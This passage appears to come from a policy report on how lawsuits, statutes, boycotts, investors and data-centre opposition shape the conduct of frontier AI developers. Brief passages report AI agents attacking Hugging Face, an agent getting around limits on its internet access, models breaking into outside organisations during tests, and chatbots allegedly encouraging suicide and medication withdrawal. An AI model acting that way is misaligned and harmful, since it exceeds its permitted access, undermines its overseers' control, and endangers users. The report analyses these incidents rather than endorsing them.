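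Character.AI filed for bankruptcy that October. F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent*, a German report relaying Reuters, says the January settlements were still neither final nor paid. The company had been losing $8 million to $9 million a month on computing and staff, so the lawsuits were only part of its trouble. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" and that Disney had agreed to pay $20 million to license Character.AI's intellectual property. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, reports that investors had valued the company at more than $1 billion in 2023. A company can therefore become unable to pay its victims long before it causes a catastrophe. The families may still collect from Google,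 because Character.AI's bankruptcy does not automatically end Google's liability.

OpenAI faces many more cases. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, sued it on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. The same day, OpenAI published a plan to improve how ChatGPT blocks harmful content and to make emergency services easier to reach, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. It introduced parental controls the next month and, in May 2026, a feature that lets ChatGPT contact another person if a user reports suicidal intentions. Babel's *Матір загиблої дівчини подала до суду на OpenAI*, a Ukrainian report, says some of these features need the user's consent in advance and work only for adults.

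In February 2026 OpenAI also removed GPT-4o, the model in many of the complaints, from the consumer version of ChatGPT. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* dates the removal to 13 February, about a day after the death of a woman whose parents say the model had helped her stop taking her epilepsy medicine. They did not sue until October, so their case can't have caused the removal, but earlier cases may have contributed.

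| Change | When | Related lawsuit | Did a judgment or settlement require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI publishes a plan for better safeguards | 26 August 2025 | Raine, filed the same day | No |
| OpenAI adds parental controls | September 2025 | Raine | No |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s | Autumn 2025 | Garcia, filed October 2024 | No; the settlement came later |
| OpenAI removes GPT-4o from consumer ChatGPT | 13 February 2026 | Several suits pending | No |
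| ChatGPT can contact another person | May 2026 | Several suits pending | No |

The dates are only weak evidence that lawsuits made these companies more careful. OpenAI must have started work on its plan of 26 August before the suit was filed that day. News coverage and pressure from politicians also began at about the same time as the suits. The lawsuits probably sped up the changes, if only because each complaint gave journalists a detailed record of what a chatbot had told someone.

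### What the courts still have to decide

In February 2026 a California court grouped 12 cases against OpenAI for joint handling. Swift's (2026) *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* reports that there were about two dozen by July, and that lawyers told the judge the number could soon reach 50 or more. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that on 1 December the families were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold the company responsible.

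National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) identifies several unsettled questions. Product liability covers products but not services, and OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service". In Garcia's case, the judge treated Character.AI's chatbot as a product because the complaint concerned specific design features. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that its answers were speech protected by the First Amendment. Developers may also invoke Section 230, which shields websites from liability for users' posts, but a chatbot's answers come from the company's own system.

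Families also have to show that the chatbot caused the harm. OpenAI argues in the Raine case that Adam misused ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Some families have made negligence, though not causation, easier to prove by citing California's ban on encouraging suicide. If a company breaks a law meant to prevent the kind of harm that followed, a court can treat the violation as evidence of negligence. Four of the eight cases in the lawyers' original request for joint handling cite the ban, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

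Complaints from November 2025 accuse OpenAI of squeezing months of planned safety tests for GPT-4o into one week so that it could launch the model a day before Google's Gemini, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. If a jury accepted this and awarded large damages, every developer would have a financial reason not to shorten its tests. A later suit with similar claims also names Sam Altman personally and asks for punitive damages.

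After a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, families filed seven suits against OpenAI. They claim that the company had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but had not told the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). If the families win, developers will probably report more users to the police. That might prevent some attacks, but it would also expose many harmless people to investigation.

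OpenAI's defeats in court so far have mostly been on procedural arguments. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit over a man who had killed his mother and then himself. OpenAI had cited a parallel suit in state court as grounds for dismissal, but the judge thought the two cases different enough for both to continue (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). He did not decide whether ChatGPT was to blame.

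### A settlement that did require something

The clearest example of a lawsuit forcing a frontier developer to pay and act is the copyright suit that authors brought against Anthropic in 2024 over its use of their books. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that training Claude on books was legal as fair use, but that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library of pirated copies. That September the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. It did not have to retrain or withdraw any model.

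The authors had more bargaining power than the families have, for three reasons. It was easy to show which books Anthropic had downloaded. The judge had let the authors sue together as a class. And copyright law allows up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, without proof of financial loss. The maximum for 480,000 books was $72 billion, far more than Anthropic could have paid in 2025. The settlement gives every developer a strong reason to get books legally, but no reason to test a model for dangerous capabilities.

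### What the statutes demand

Statutory duties can apply before anyone has suffered harm. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model above its compute threshold. All must publish a report on each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

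Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Every three months they must send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of their models, which could reveal a danger before a model is released. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

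The law also penalises a large developer for breaking its own framework. The company can avoid penalties by promising little, though customers and journalists would be able to see that its framework was vague. Staff who report catastrophic risks can sue if the company retaliates. Once an employee has shown a violation, the company must prove that it had independent and legitimate reasons for its actions, as Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* explains.

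New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting serious incidents. According to AI Policy Daily, the state began registering large developers in November 2026, which have until 1 January to sign up. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

In September 2026, California also passed SB 1119, known as "Adam's Law", to protect children who use companion chatbots. It requires independent child-safety audits and protocols for responding to talk of self-harm, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Unlike SB 53, SB 1119 also lets a child sue, but the child must have suffered actual harm, according to Mondaq's *CALIFORNIA OPENS THE COURTHOUSE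 DOOR*.

Two other Californian bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with the people who check developers. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 proposed that state-approved private bodies certify AI models, and that certification give the developer a defence in some injury suits. This would make developers more careful only if certifiers required at least as much care as the threat of a lawsuit prompts. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors register with the state and follow rules on conflicts of interest. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* lists AI auditing among the subjects of the bills that legislators passed in August 2026, but a bill signed that autumn would not normally take effect until the following January.

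The EU's AI Act has the largest fines. Since August 2025 it has required developers of new general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model in Europe, which could cost the company more than the fine.

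The table compares these penalties with revenue of $35 billion a year, roughly what thezvi's estimate per employee implies for Anthropic.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Compared with revenue of $35 billion |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.003%, or 15 minutes' revenue |
| RAISE Act | $3 million per repeat violation | 0.009%, or 45 minutes' revenue |
| SB 1119 | $15,000 per child for each intentional violation | $1.5 billion, or 4.3%, if it affected 100,000 children |
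| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide revenue | $1.05 billion, or 11 days' revenue |

How a law counts violations can therefore matter more than the size of the penalty for each one. A $15,000 penalty that grows with the number of children affected can exceed a $1 million penalty for hiding a serious incident, because hiding the incident may count as only one violation.

### Enforcement so far

The most visible enforcement in 2026 used older laws against deceiving consumers. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the suits mainly allege that OpenAI told consumers, especially parents, that its products were safe when they were harmful. The eight October suits share lawyers and long identical passages, but nine state courts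 will now consider many of the same claims, so OpenAI could win in one and lose in another.

Besides their claims about chatbots and children, these suits accuse OpenAI of failing to control AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The states cite OpenAI's admission that its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Iowa has a separate claim about how the company tests agents. The states also cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research as evidence that it only pretended to be safe. If they win on that point, any developer that breaks a public promise about safety will face a legal risk. Developers might respond by keeping their promises or by making fewer of them.

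The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that the agency confirmed the investigation on 30 September 2026 but did not say whether it had found any violations. Two weeks later it demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first act of deception. It more often negotiates an order, typically lasting 20 years, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Such an order could require outside audits of a developer's safeguards, which would change its daily work more than a single payment would.

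The newer laws have had little time to work. New York's has not taken effect, and the European Commission has been able to impose fines only since August. SpaceXAI faces a Clean Air Act suit and investigations into images that Grok produced, but neither depends on a law written for frontier models.

### Are fines just a cost of doing business?

SB 53's $1 million penalty per violation would not persuade a company to hold back a profitable model, so critics are partly right when they argue, as they often do, that rich companies treat fines as an ordinary expense. If a new model raised a developer's $35 billion annual revenue by just 1%, delaying it by a week would cost about $6.7 million, more than six times the penalty. A company that cared only about money would break the law before it accepted the delay. But SB 53 mostly requires documents and reports, which cost far less than a delay,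 so the penalty may well be enough to get a company to publish a framework.

Facebook's history suggests that even far larger fines may not worry investors. In 2019 the company, now Meta, agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its previous year's revenue, for breaking an earlier FTC privacy order. Its share price rose when the news came out. In August 2026 Meta settled with dozens of states over harm to young people from social media, as ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) reports. Mondaq gives a figure of up to $17.1 billion, evidently for this settlement. But Meta also agreed to major changes to protect young users, which could affect its business for longer than the payment.

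A common reply to the critics is that lawsuits matter more for the information they bring out than for the money. In discovery, each side must hand over relevant documents before trial, so claimants can obtain internal emails and test results. Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI over its change from a non-profit to a business brought to light a 2017 diary entry in which co-founder Greg Brockman wrote, "Making the money for us sounds great and all". The judge cited the diary when she explained why the case should go to a jury, according to The Independent's *Judge indicates Elon Musk's fraud lawsuit against OpenAI will head to trial*.

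Similar documents about safety tests could help other victims prove their cases, which would make a developer more likely to have to pay. However, claimants get these documents only if their case reaches discovery, and a settlement can keep them secret. Employees who expect a court to read their messages may stop writing down their concerns, which would make problems harder to fix inside the company.

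Laws that require disclosure work in a similar way. Officials and victims can compare a developer's conduct with its published framework and incident reports. The states' use of OpenAI's admissions suggests that this can happen quickly, but it also gives companies a reason to admit less. A legal duty to report weakens that incentive if the penalty for not reporting is larger than what the company expects to lose by reporting, which a $1 million penalty often won't be.

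Securities law involves much larger sums. People who buy shares in a public offering can recover their losses if the prospectus contained an important false statement, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. If a false claim about Anthropic's safeguards came to light and caused the shares it sold for $81.3 billion to fall 10% below the offering price, the buyers could claim up to about $8.1 billion, more than 8,000 times the maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53. This gives the company's executives and lawyers a strong reason to check what it tells investors about safety. But the law only protects investors from being misled. A developer that frankly warns them that its products could cause a catastrophe has largely protected itself against such a claim, even if it does nothing to make the products safer for the public.

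## What can a loss of legitimacy do to a developer?

A company can lose customers over conduct that no law forbids. When OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to supply the Pentagon with AI models for classified work, many Americans deleted ChatGPT, and within three days the company was rewriting the contract.

The sociologist Mark Suchman distinguished three kinds of legitimacy in *Managing Legitimacy* (1995). Pragmatic legitimacy comes from self-interest, as when a programmer supports Anthropic because Claude saves her time. Moral legitimacy comes from a judgement that the company is doing the right thing. Cognitive legitimacy means that people take the company for granted, as when office workers have used ChatGPT for years and never ask whether they should. A scandal can destroy a company's moral legitimacy while customers stay because they find its products useful and are used to them.

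A bad reputation harms a developer only when people act on it. Customers can leave, staff can resign or refuse work, and investors and partners can withdraw. Officials can also act against an unpopular company with less fear of a public outcry. Suchman describes two ways for a company to repair the damage. It can explain itself, or it can take the much harder step of changing how it works, for example by letting in outside monitors.

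### What pulp mills did for their neighbours

*Social License and Environment Protection* (Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton, 2002) studied 14 pulp mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Pulp mills are a hard test for social licence because competition is fierce and customers rarely pay extra for greener paper, so managers struggle to get money for anything the law doesn't require. The researchers held about 70 interviews with mill managers, regulators, activists and others. They chose three mills for their good environmental reputations, two for average or poor ones, and most of the rest for their location.

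Most of the mills went further than the law required. On average they released 37% of the water pollution their permits allowed. One spent $13 million on an odour-control system that no law required because, the manager said, the company wanted "to pacify the community". Complaints fell from more than 300 a year to about 50 so far in the year of the interview.

Public pressure also led to tighter laws. In 1988, highly toxic dioxins turned up in shellfish near mills in British Columbia. After protests by Greenpeace and others, the province tightened its pollution rules in 1989, and two years later it told mills to stop discharging chlorinated organic compounds by the end of 2002. Greenpeace also organised a German boycott of chlorine-bleached paper. Between 1991 and 1998, the discharge of these compounds from the province's dirtiest mill fell from 6 kilograms per ton of pulp to about 0.7.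 American mills cut theirs far less, but they faced no such rule and fewer of them sold to Europe, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the law from that of the customers. Gunningham and colleagues argue that legal, social and economic pressures often work by strengthening each other.

The study has two main weaknesses. The researchers could not measure how much social pressure each mill faced, and they relied heavily on managers, who may prefer to describe themselves as good neighbours. Also, not every mill gave in to pressure. One refused to let community groups in even though active local opponents seemed likely to block its new waste dump.

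Customers can't tell from a chatbot's answers how well an AI developer guards its model weights or how long it tested for dangerous capabilities. Dioxin from pulp mills was similarly hard to notice. Neighbours could smell whether a mill had kept its promises about odour, but they couldn't smell dioxin, which became a public issue only after someone tested the shellfish. A good reputation can also discourage scrutiny. When Greenpeace considered a campaign against one well-liked company, local people were so hostile to the idea that Greenpeace moved on to easier targets.

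### When boycotts win

The sociologist Brayden King studied boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005 in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), using newspaper reports to identify the boycotts and the companies that conceded. Companies were more likely to concede when the boycott attracted a lot of press coverage, and when their sales or reputation had already been declining.

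This suggests that a boycott can succeed without driving away many customers, because managers also want the bad publicity to stop. But newspapers ignore many small boycotts, which probably fail more often, so King's sample may make boycotts look more effective than they are. A reported concession doesn't show that the company changed its behaviour permanently.

OpenAI was vulnerable in the way King describes. *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a brief from the app analytics company Apptopia, estimates that ChatGPT's share of American daily users of the seven biggest chatbot apps fell from 57% in August 2025 to 42% in February 2026. Three weeks before the Pentagon deal, Fortune (2026) reported that visits to ChatGPT's website had fallen by 5.6% in December, while visits to Google's Gemini had risen by 28%.

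### The boycott of ChatGPT

Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract on Friday 27 February over its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that OpenAI announced its own deal hours later. A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. The campaign claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action, but according to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT*, this included people who had only shared a message or registered on its website.

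The most widely repeated figure, from the analytics company Sensor Tower, is that uninstalls rose by 295%. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reported that Americans removed the app almost four times as often on Saturday 28 February as on the day before. This is a change in the rate of uninstalling, and doesn't mean that most users left. If one user in 1,000 had deleted the app on the Friday, about four in 1,000 would have done so on the Saturday. Lee doesn't give the underlying numbers, so we can't tell from the report how many people left.

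Other measures show a smaller effect. The app's American daily users fell by 13% on the Saturday, but people may use it less at weekends, and the fall was only about 2% compared with the previous week. Visits to the website fell more, by 17% from the previous week. Worldwide, the app's daily users rose by 3% on the Monday. *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn’t Zero-Sum* (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2026) quotes Daniel McCarthy, a marketing professor, as saying that OpenAI's active users were "basically flat" just after the boycott began, while Anthropic's went "way up".

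The table follows both apps over the next six months. Shares are of American daily users of the leading chatbot apps.

| When | ChatGPT | Claude | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 42% share | Nearly 4% share; top of Apple's US app chart on the 28th | Apptopia |
| March | 38.7% share, though downloads rose 8% | 10% share | Apptopia |
| May | US daily users 12% lower than at the start of the year | About 17% share | Apptopia |
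| August | Still the largest chatbot app | 14.4% share, down from 16.6% in July | Apptopia |

Uninstalls remained high, at 413% above the previous year's level in March and 132% above it in April, according to Sensor Tower figures cited by Futurism. Some of that increase must come from growth, since an app with more users also has more uninstalls. The steep fall between the two months suggests that most of the anger had passed by late spring. In May ChatGPT reached a billion monthly users worldwide, faster than any app before it, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026).

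Claude's gains lasted longer, but the boycott explains only part of them. In early March Apptopia credited the app's rise mainly to a better product and advertising, because it had been climbing since late January. Claude's biggest monthly jump came after that, in March, so the dispute probably helped. But many of the new users seem to have kept ChatGPT as well, since the share of Claude's users who also used ChatGPT rose from 58% in January to 66% in May.

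OpenAI's financial loss is harder to estimate. McCarthy points out that hundreds of millions of its users pay nothing. When one of them leaves, OpenAI loses a possible future subscriber but also saves the cost of answering their questions. A campaign among paying businesses would hurt OpenAI more, but it would have to overcome those businesses' dependence on their AI suppliers, which many executives admit to.

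### What OpenAI changed in the contract

By Monday 2 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon had agreed on new wording for their contract. Axios reported that Sam Altman had approached the Pentagon to rework it after a widespread backlash, and that the parties had not yet signed the change. Altman told employees that the company shouldn't have rushed the announcement, which "just looked opportunistic and sloppy".

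The original contract, as quoted in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. This left a gap for information data brokers sell, such as people's locations, web browsing and finances. Under the new text, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and the ban extends to personal data the government buys. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

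These changes, made over a weekend, are substantial, but the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for argument. An agency that collected Americans' data while looking for foreigners might say that it had not deliberately watched any Americans. The Pentagon can still use the models for "all lawful purposes". The unchanged clause on autonomous weapons forbids the AI to direct them independently only where law or policy already requires human control. OpenAI says it has other protections, because it runs the models on its own cloud systems with its own safeguards and keeps security-cleared staff involved. The Intercept (2026) wrote that the company's muddled messages had only raised more questions.

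The public reaction is the best explanation for the amendment, given how quickly the amendment followed and what Altman said about it. It's less clear whose reaction mattered most, because customers, journalists, civil-liberties groups and OpenAI's own employees were all complaining at once. The campaign fell well short of its larger aim, since OpenAI kept the contract.

### Employees and investors

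Employees know more about a developer's precautions than customers do, and they are hard to replace. In July 2026 a staff letter called "Pacing the Frontier" raised the question of how fast the companies should go. Two months later Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". The similar titles suggest that executives were responding to their staff's concerns, though Amodei could have come to the same view without the letter.

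Individual resignations attract attention but remove little labour. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher quit in September, warning that the leading AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and that a colleague put the chance of AI causing human extinction above 10%. Anthropic still completed its record share sale two months later. Either investors didn't believe the warning, or they expected to make money before it came true. A shareholder who thinks a catastrophe would ruin every other investment too has little reason to avoid Anthropic's shares in particular.

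Anthropic told investors that its reputation partly depends on its rivals. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes its warning that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could cause "broad reputational damage to the AI industry", along with a public backlash and sweeping regulation. This weakens each company's incentive to be careful, because a careless developer bears only part of the harm from its own accident, and careful developers are harmed too. It also gives the more careful companies a commercial reason to want rules that bind everyone.

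So far, general unease about AI has not made people give up the products. Apptopia cites a Pew survey in which 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021. Downloads of the leading chatbots fell by 28% between March and August 2026, but remaining users were spending more time in each app except Grok. In Suchman's terms, AI companies were losing moral legitimacy while their products kept pragmatic legitimacy.

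### How campaigners changed OpenAI's restructuring

Campaigners did better in 2025, when they could appeal to officials who had power over OpenAI's plans. OpenAI began as a charity and later set up a business under the charity's control. In December 2024 it announced a plan that would have ended that control. The charity's assets had to keep serving its charitable purpose, and the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, could sue to enforce this.

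A coalition of Californian charities urged the state's attorney general to act. In April 2025 former OpenAI employees, academics and others published an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, asking both officials to stop the plan. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control, and said it had made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general.

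The officials let a revised restructuring go ahead that October, with conditions attached. Under the conditions, a safety committee of the non-profit's board can stop a model's release, and on safety questions the business's directors must consider the company's mission rather than its shareholders' profits. OpenAI also got much of what it wanted, because it could now offer investors ordinary shares without the old limits on returns.

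The campaigners could not have blocked the plan themselves. They supplied arguments, evidence from former insiders and a reason for elected officials to spend time on the case, and the officials had the legal power to make OpenAI listen. The mills in British Columbia faced the same combination when public anger over dioxin led to new regulations. Nobody has yet seen the safety committee use its power to stop a release that the business wanted.

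### Promises without a penalty

Developers also try to protect their legitimacy by making voluntary commitments. In 2023 the leading American AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models, protect their weights and share information about risks. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

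A company with a low score disclosed little, but it may have done more than it disclosed. A developer might guard its weights well and say nothing about it, partly to avoid helping thieves. But a promise that outsiders can't check does little for public trust, so disclosing too little is a failing even if some of the companies were careful.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, grades developers in its *AI Safety Index*. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies, including Meta and xAI, got grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent AI from threatening human existence. The grades depend on the judgement of a panel of experts and on how much each company discloses. An index like this could work like the provincial "score card" for Canadian pulp mills,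 whose managers told Gunningham and colleagues that it kept them in compliance. But that score card reported measured pollution and legal violations, whereas an AI developer can dismiss a low grade as a difference of opinion.

A company can easily withdraw a promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026. It had pledged to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Its revised policy dropped that pledge, and the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Pausing could hand the lead to a less careful rival, which is a serious argument for the change, but such a pledge is supposed to withstand competitive pressure.

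The change did not visibly hurt Anthropic with consumers. Claude topped the app chart that same month, as people rewarded the company for standing up to the Pentagon. A confrontation with the government is easier to follow than the terms of a safety policy, which interest few people outside the field. A developer may gain more legitimacy from one dramatic refusal than from years of careful testing.

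### Why did OpenAI and Anthropic pause?

Both companies paused some of their training later in 2026. OpenAI did so after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and again in September after an agent got around the limits on its internet access. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three outside organisations during security tests, suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

The companies said they were reacting to what they had found in their systems. That is plausible, because a developer that can't control its agents has a practical problem whatever the public thinks. But an attack on another company can also lead to lawsuits, investigations and bad publicity, and both developers were preparing to sell shares. The best way to separate these motives would be to check whether the companies paused after equally serious incidents that no outsider knew about, but only the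 companies could supply that evidence.

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, agreement within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic promised to take the first step unilaterally, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators inside a company could see precautions that customers can't, but their value will depend on what they are allowed to inspect and publish, and whether the company can dismiss them.

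The table sorts the main changes by the cause that has the best support.

| Change | Best-supported cause | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI leaves its non-profit in control, May 2025 | Official pressure, which campaigners had encouraged | Elon Musk's lawsuit over the same plan |
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause, February 2026 | Competition | Doubts about whether the old policy was workable |
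| OpenAI amends its Pentagon contract, March 2026 | Public standing | Complaints from staff; a wish to calm the wider dispute |
| Anthropic trains a new classifier for Fable 5, June 2026 | Official pressure | Its own wish to fix the flaw |
| OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training, 2026 | Internal findings, by their own accounts | Investigations, publicity and planned share sales |
| Both promise to admit outside evaluators, September 2026 | Unclear | Staff concerns, the summer's incidents, a wish to avoid stricter rules |

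### Statements instead of changes

Critics object that public pressure mostly produces statements. A company under attack can publish principles, apologise and wait for people to lose interest, which costs less than changing its products. Plenty of evidence supports this view. Some pulp mills answered complaints with public-relations campaigns in local schools, and the AI companies' record on their White House commitments is poor.

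Still, the critics' view doesn't fit every case. The mill that spent $13 million on odour control made a physical change it could not easily reverse. OpenAI's non-profit kept its control of the business, and the attorneys general can hold the company to the conditions they set. The companies that paused training lost time in a close race, although they could end the pauses whenever they chose.

The Pentagon amendment is harder to categorize. It is part of a contract, so it binds the government more than a blog post would, and OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. But the work is classified, so if an agency used the models to search purchased location data on Americans, the users who had deleted ChatGPT over surveillance would probably never find out. OpenAI would have to choose between confronting a powerful customer and keeping quiet.

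Public pressure seems most likely to change a developer's conduct when outsiders can check the result, or when someone with legal power takes up the cause. It works poorly on precautions that only insiders can see, including most of those that protect the public from a dangerous model.

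## What happens when communities refuse data centres?

People who live near a data centre can hear its fans and read their own electricity bills, so they can judge its effects without an insider's help. They also live close to the officials who can refuse permission for it. Local authorities make most US permitting decisions, so even a supportive White House has little control over project delays, according to Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, a survey of opposition in 28 states.

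### How a complaint becomes a refusal

Most of these fights start with zoning, the local rules about what people can build where. A developer that wants to put a data centre on farmland usually has to ask the council or county board to rezone the land. Residents can press the members to vote no, and can also replace them. Voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials in June 2023 for supporting a $100 million data centre, and the new board cancelled the project a month later. If the zoning already allows a data centre, the developer can build one "by right", without a political vote, and opponents have to get the rules changed or go to court.

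A data centre also needs permits. One with its own gas turbines needs an air permit, usually from a state agency, and one that draws or discharges a lot of water may need a water permit. Opponents can object to either application and challenge the agency's decision. If the site will use the public grid, the utility or grid operator must approve the connection. A state can delay that approval for every large project at once, as Texas did in August 2026.

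Opponents can also take part in rate cases, in which a state commission decides how much a utility may charge and how to divide its costs between households and large users. A rate case won't normally stop a data centre, but it can make the owner pay for more of the power lines and generation that the site needs. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites studies projecting that data centres will raise wholesale electricity costs by 6% to 29% by the end of the decade, so households have an interest in the outcome.

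Residents can sometimes bypass their council with a referendum. *Public opposition to construction of new data centers* describes how voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, passed a 2026 referendum requiring their approval for large tax incentives. A moratorium goes further by suspending approvals while officials write new rules. WAMC's *Gov. Hochul, with AOC and Pat Ryan* (2026) reports that the town board of East Fishkill, New York, passed a three-year moratorium in June 2026 after an outcry over a possible one-gigawatt data centre that could have been the state's largest.

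A local refusal doesn't always last. Residents of Saline, Michigan, opposed a $16 billion data centre, but construction began weeks after the vote against it, according to Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026). In what appears to be the same dispute, the technology newsletter Gradient Flow reports that a small township voted 4–1 against rezoning, the developer sued, and the township settled rather than keep fighting a much richer opponent. The Saline site is part of OpenAI's Stargate programme, so in this case a frontier developer got its data centre despite the vote.

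### How one Missouri town ended a project

Residents of Peculiar, Missouri, had more success. Diode Ventures proposed building Harper Road Technology Park, a $1.5 billion data-centre campus, in the town. A residents' group called Don't Dump Data in Peculiar objected to the noise, the site's appearance and the likely effect on property values. After residents protested in June 2024, the town's Board of Aldermen sent the proposal back to the planning committee in August. On 3 October the planning commission announced an ordinance removing data centres from the town's zoning code from 17 October, after which Diode could no longer apply to build one. Because the ordinance excluded all data centres, the town did not have to show that Diode's plans were worse than anyone else's.

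Other developers withdraw before officials reach a final decision, and some return later with a new plan. DC Blox wanted to build a $500 million, 50-megawatt data centre in Henrico County, Virginia. In July 2024 the county's planning commission deferred the proposal over noise and appearance, and in November the company withdrew it. Three months later, DC Blox announced a single-storey building a third of the size on the same site. It would stand behind a self-storage business, farther from neighbours' homes, on land that did not need rezoning.

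### What the totals count

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 by the end of March, across 49 states. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) covers the next quarter.

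| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Announced value | Opposition groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| About two years to March 2025 | 6 blocked, the rest delayed | $64 billion | 142 |
| 2025 | At least 48 | $156 billion | 396 |
| January–March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion | 833 |
| April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | 843 |

The value fell by almost half in the spring but was still well above the 2025 average of $39 billion a quarter. The number of groups had nearly stopped growing. Comparisons with the first row are less reliable because that survey covered fewer states. The figures are also only approximate, since Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* gives the total for 2025 as $156 billion in one paragraph and $152 billion in another.

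Data Center Watch counts a project as blocked if officials definitively refuse it or the developer withdraws it in response to local opposition. It counts a project as delayed if opponents have disrupted its timetable but the developer is still seeking approval. Of the early $64 billion, $18 billion was blocked and $46 billion delayed. The free summary for early 2026 doesn't separate the two categories. Fortune reports more than 20 cancellations that quarter, compared with 25 in all of 2025 and six in 2024. If Fortune's count is comparable with the count of 75 projects, a little over a quarter of those projects were cancelled.

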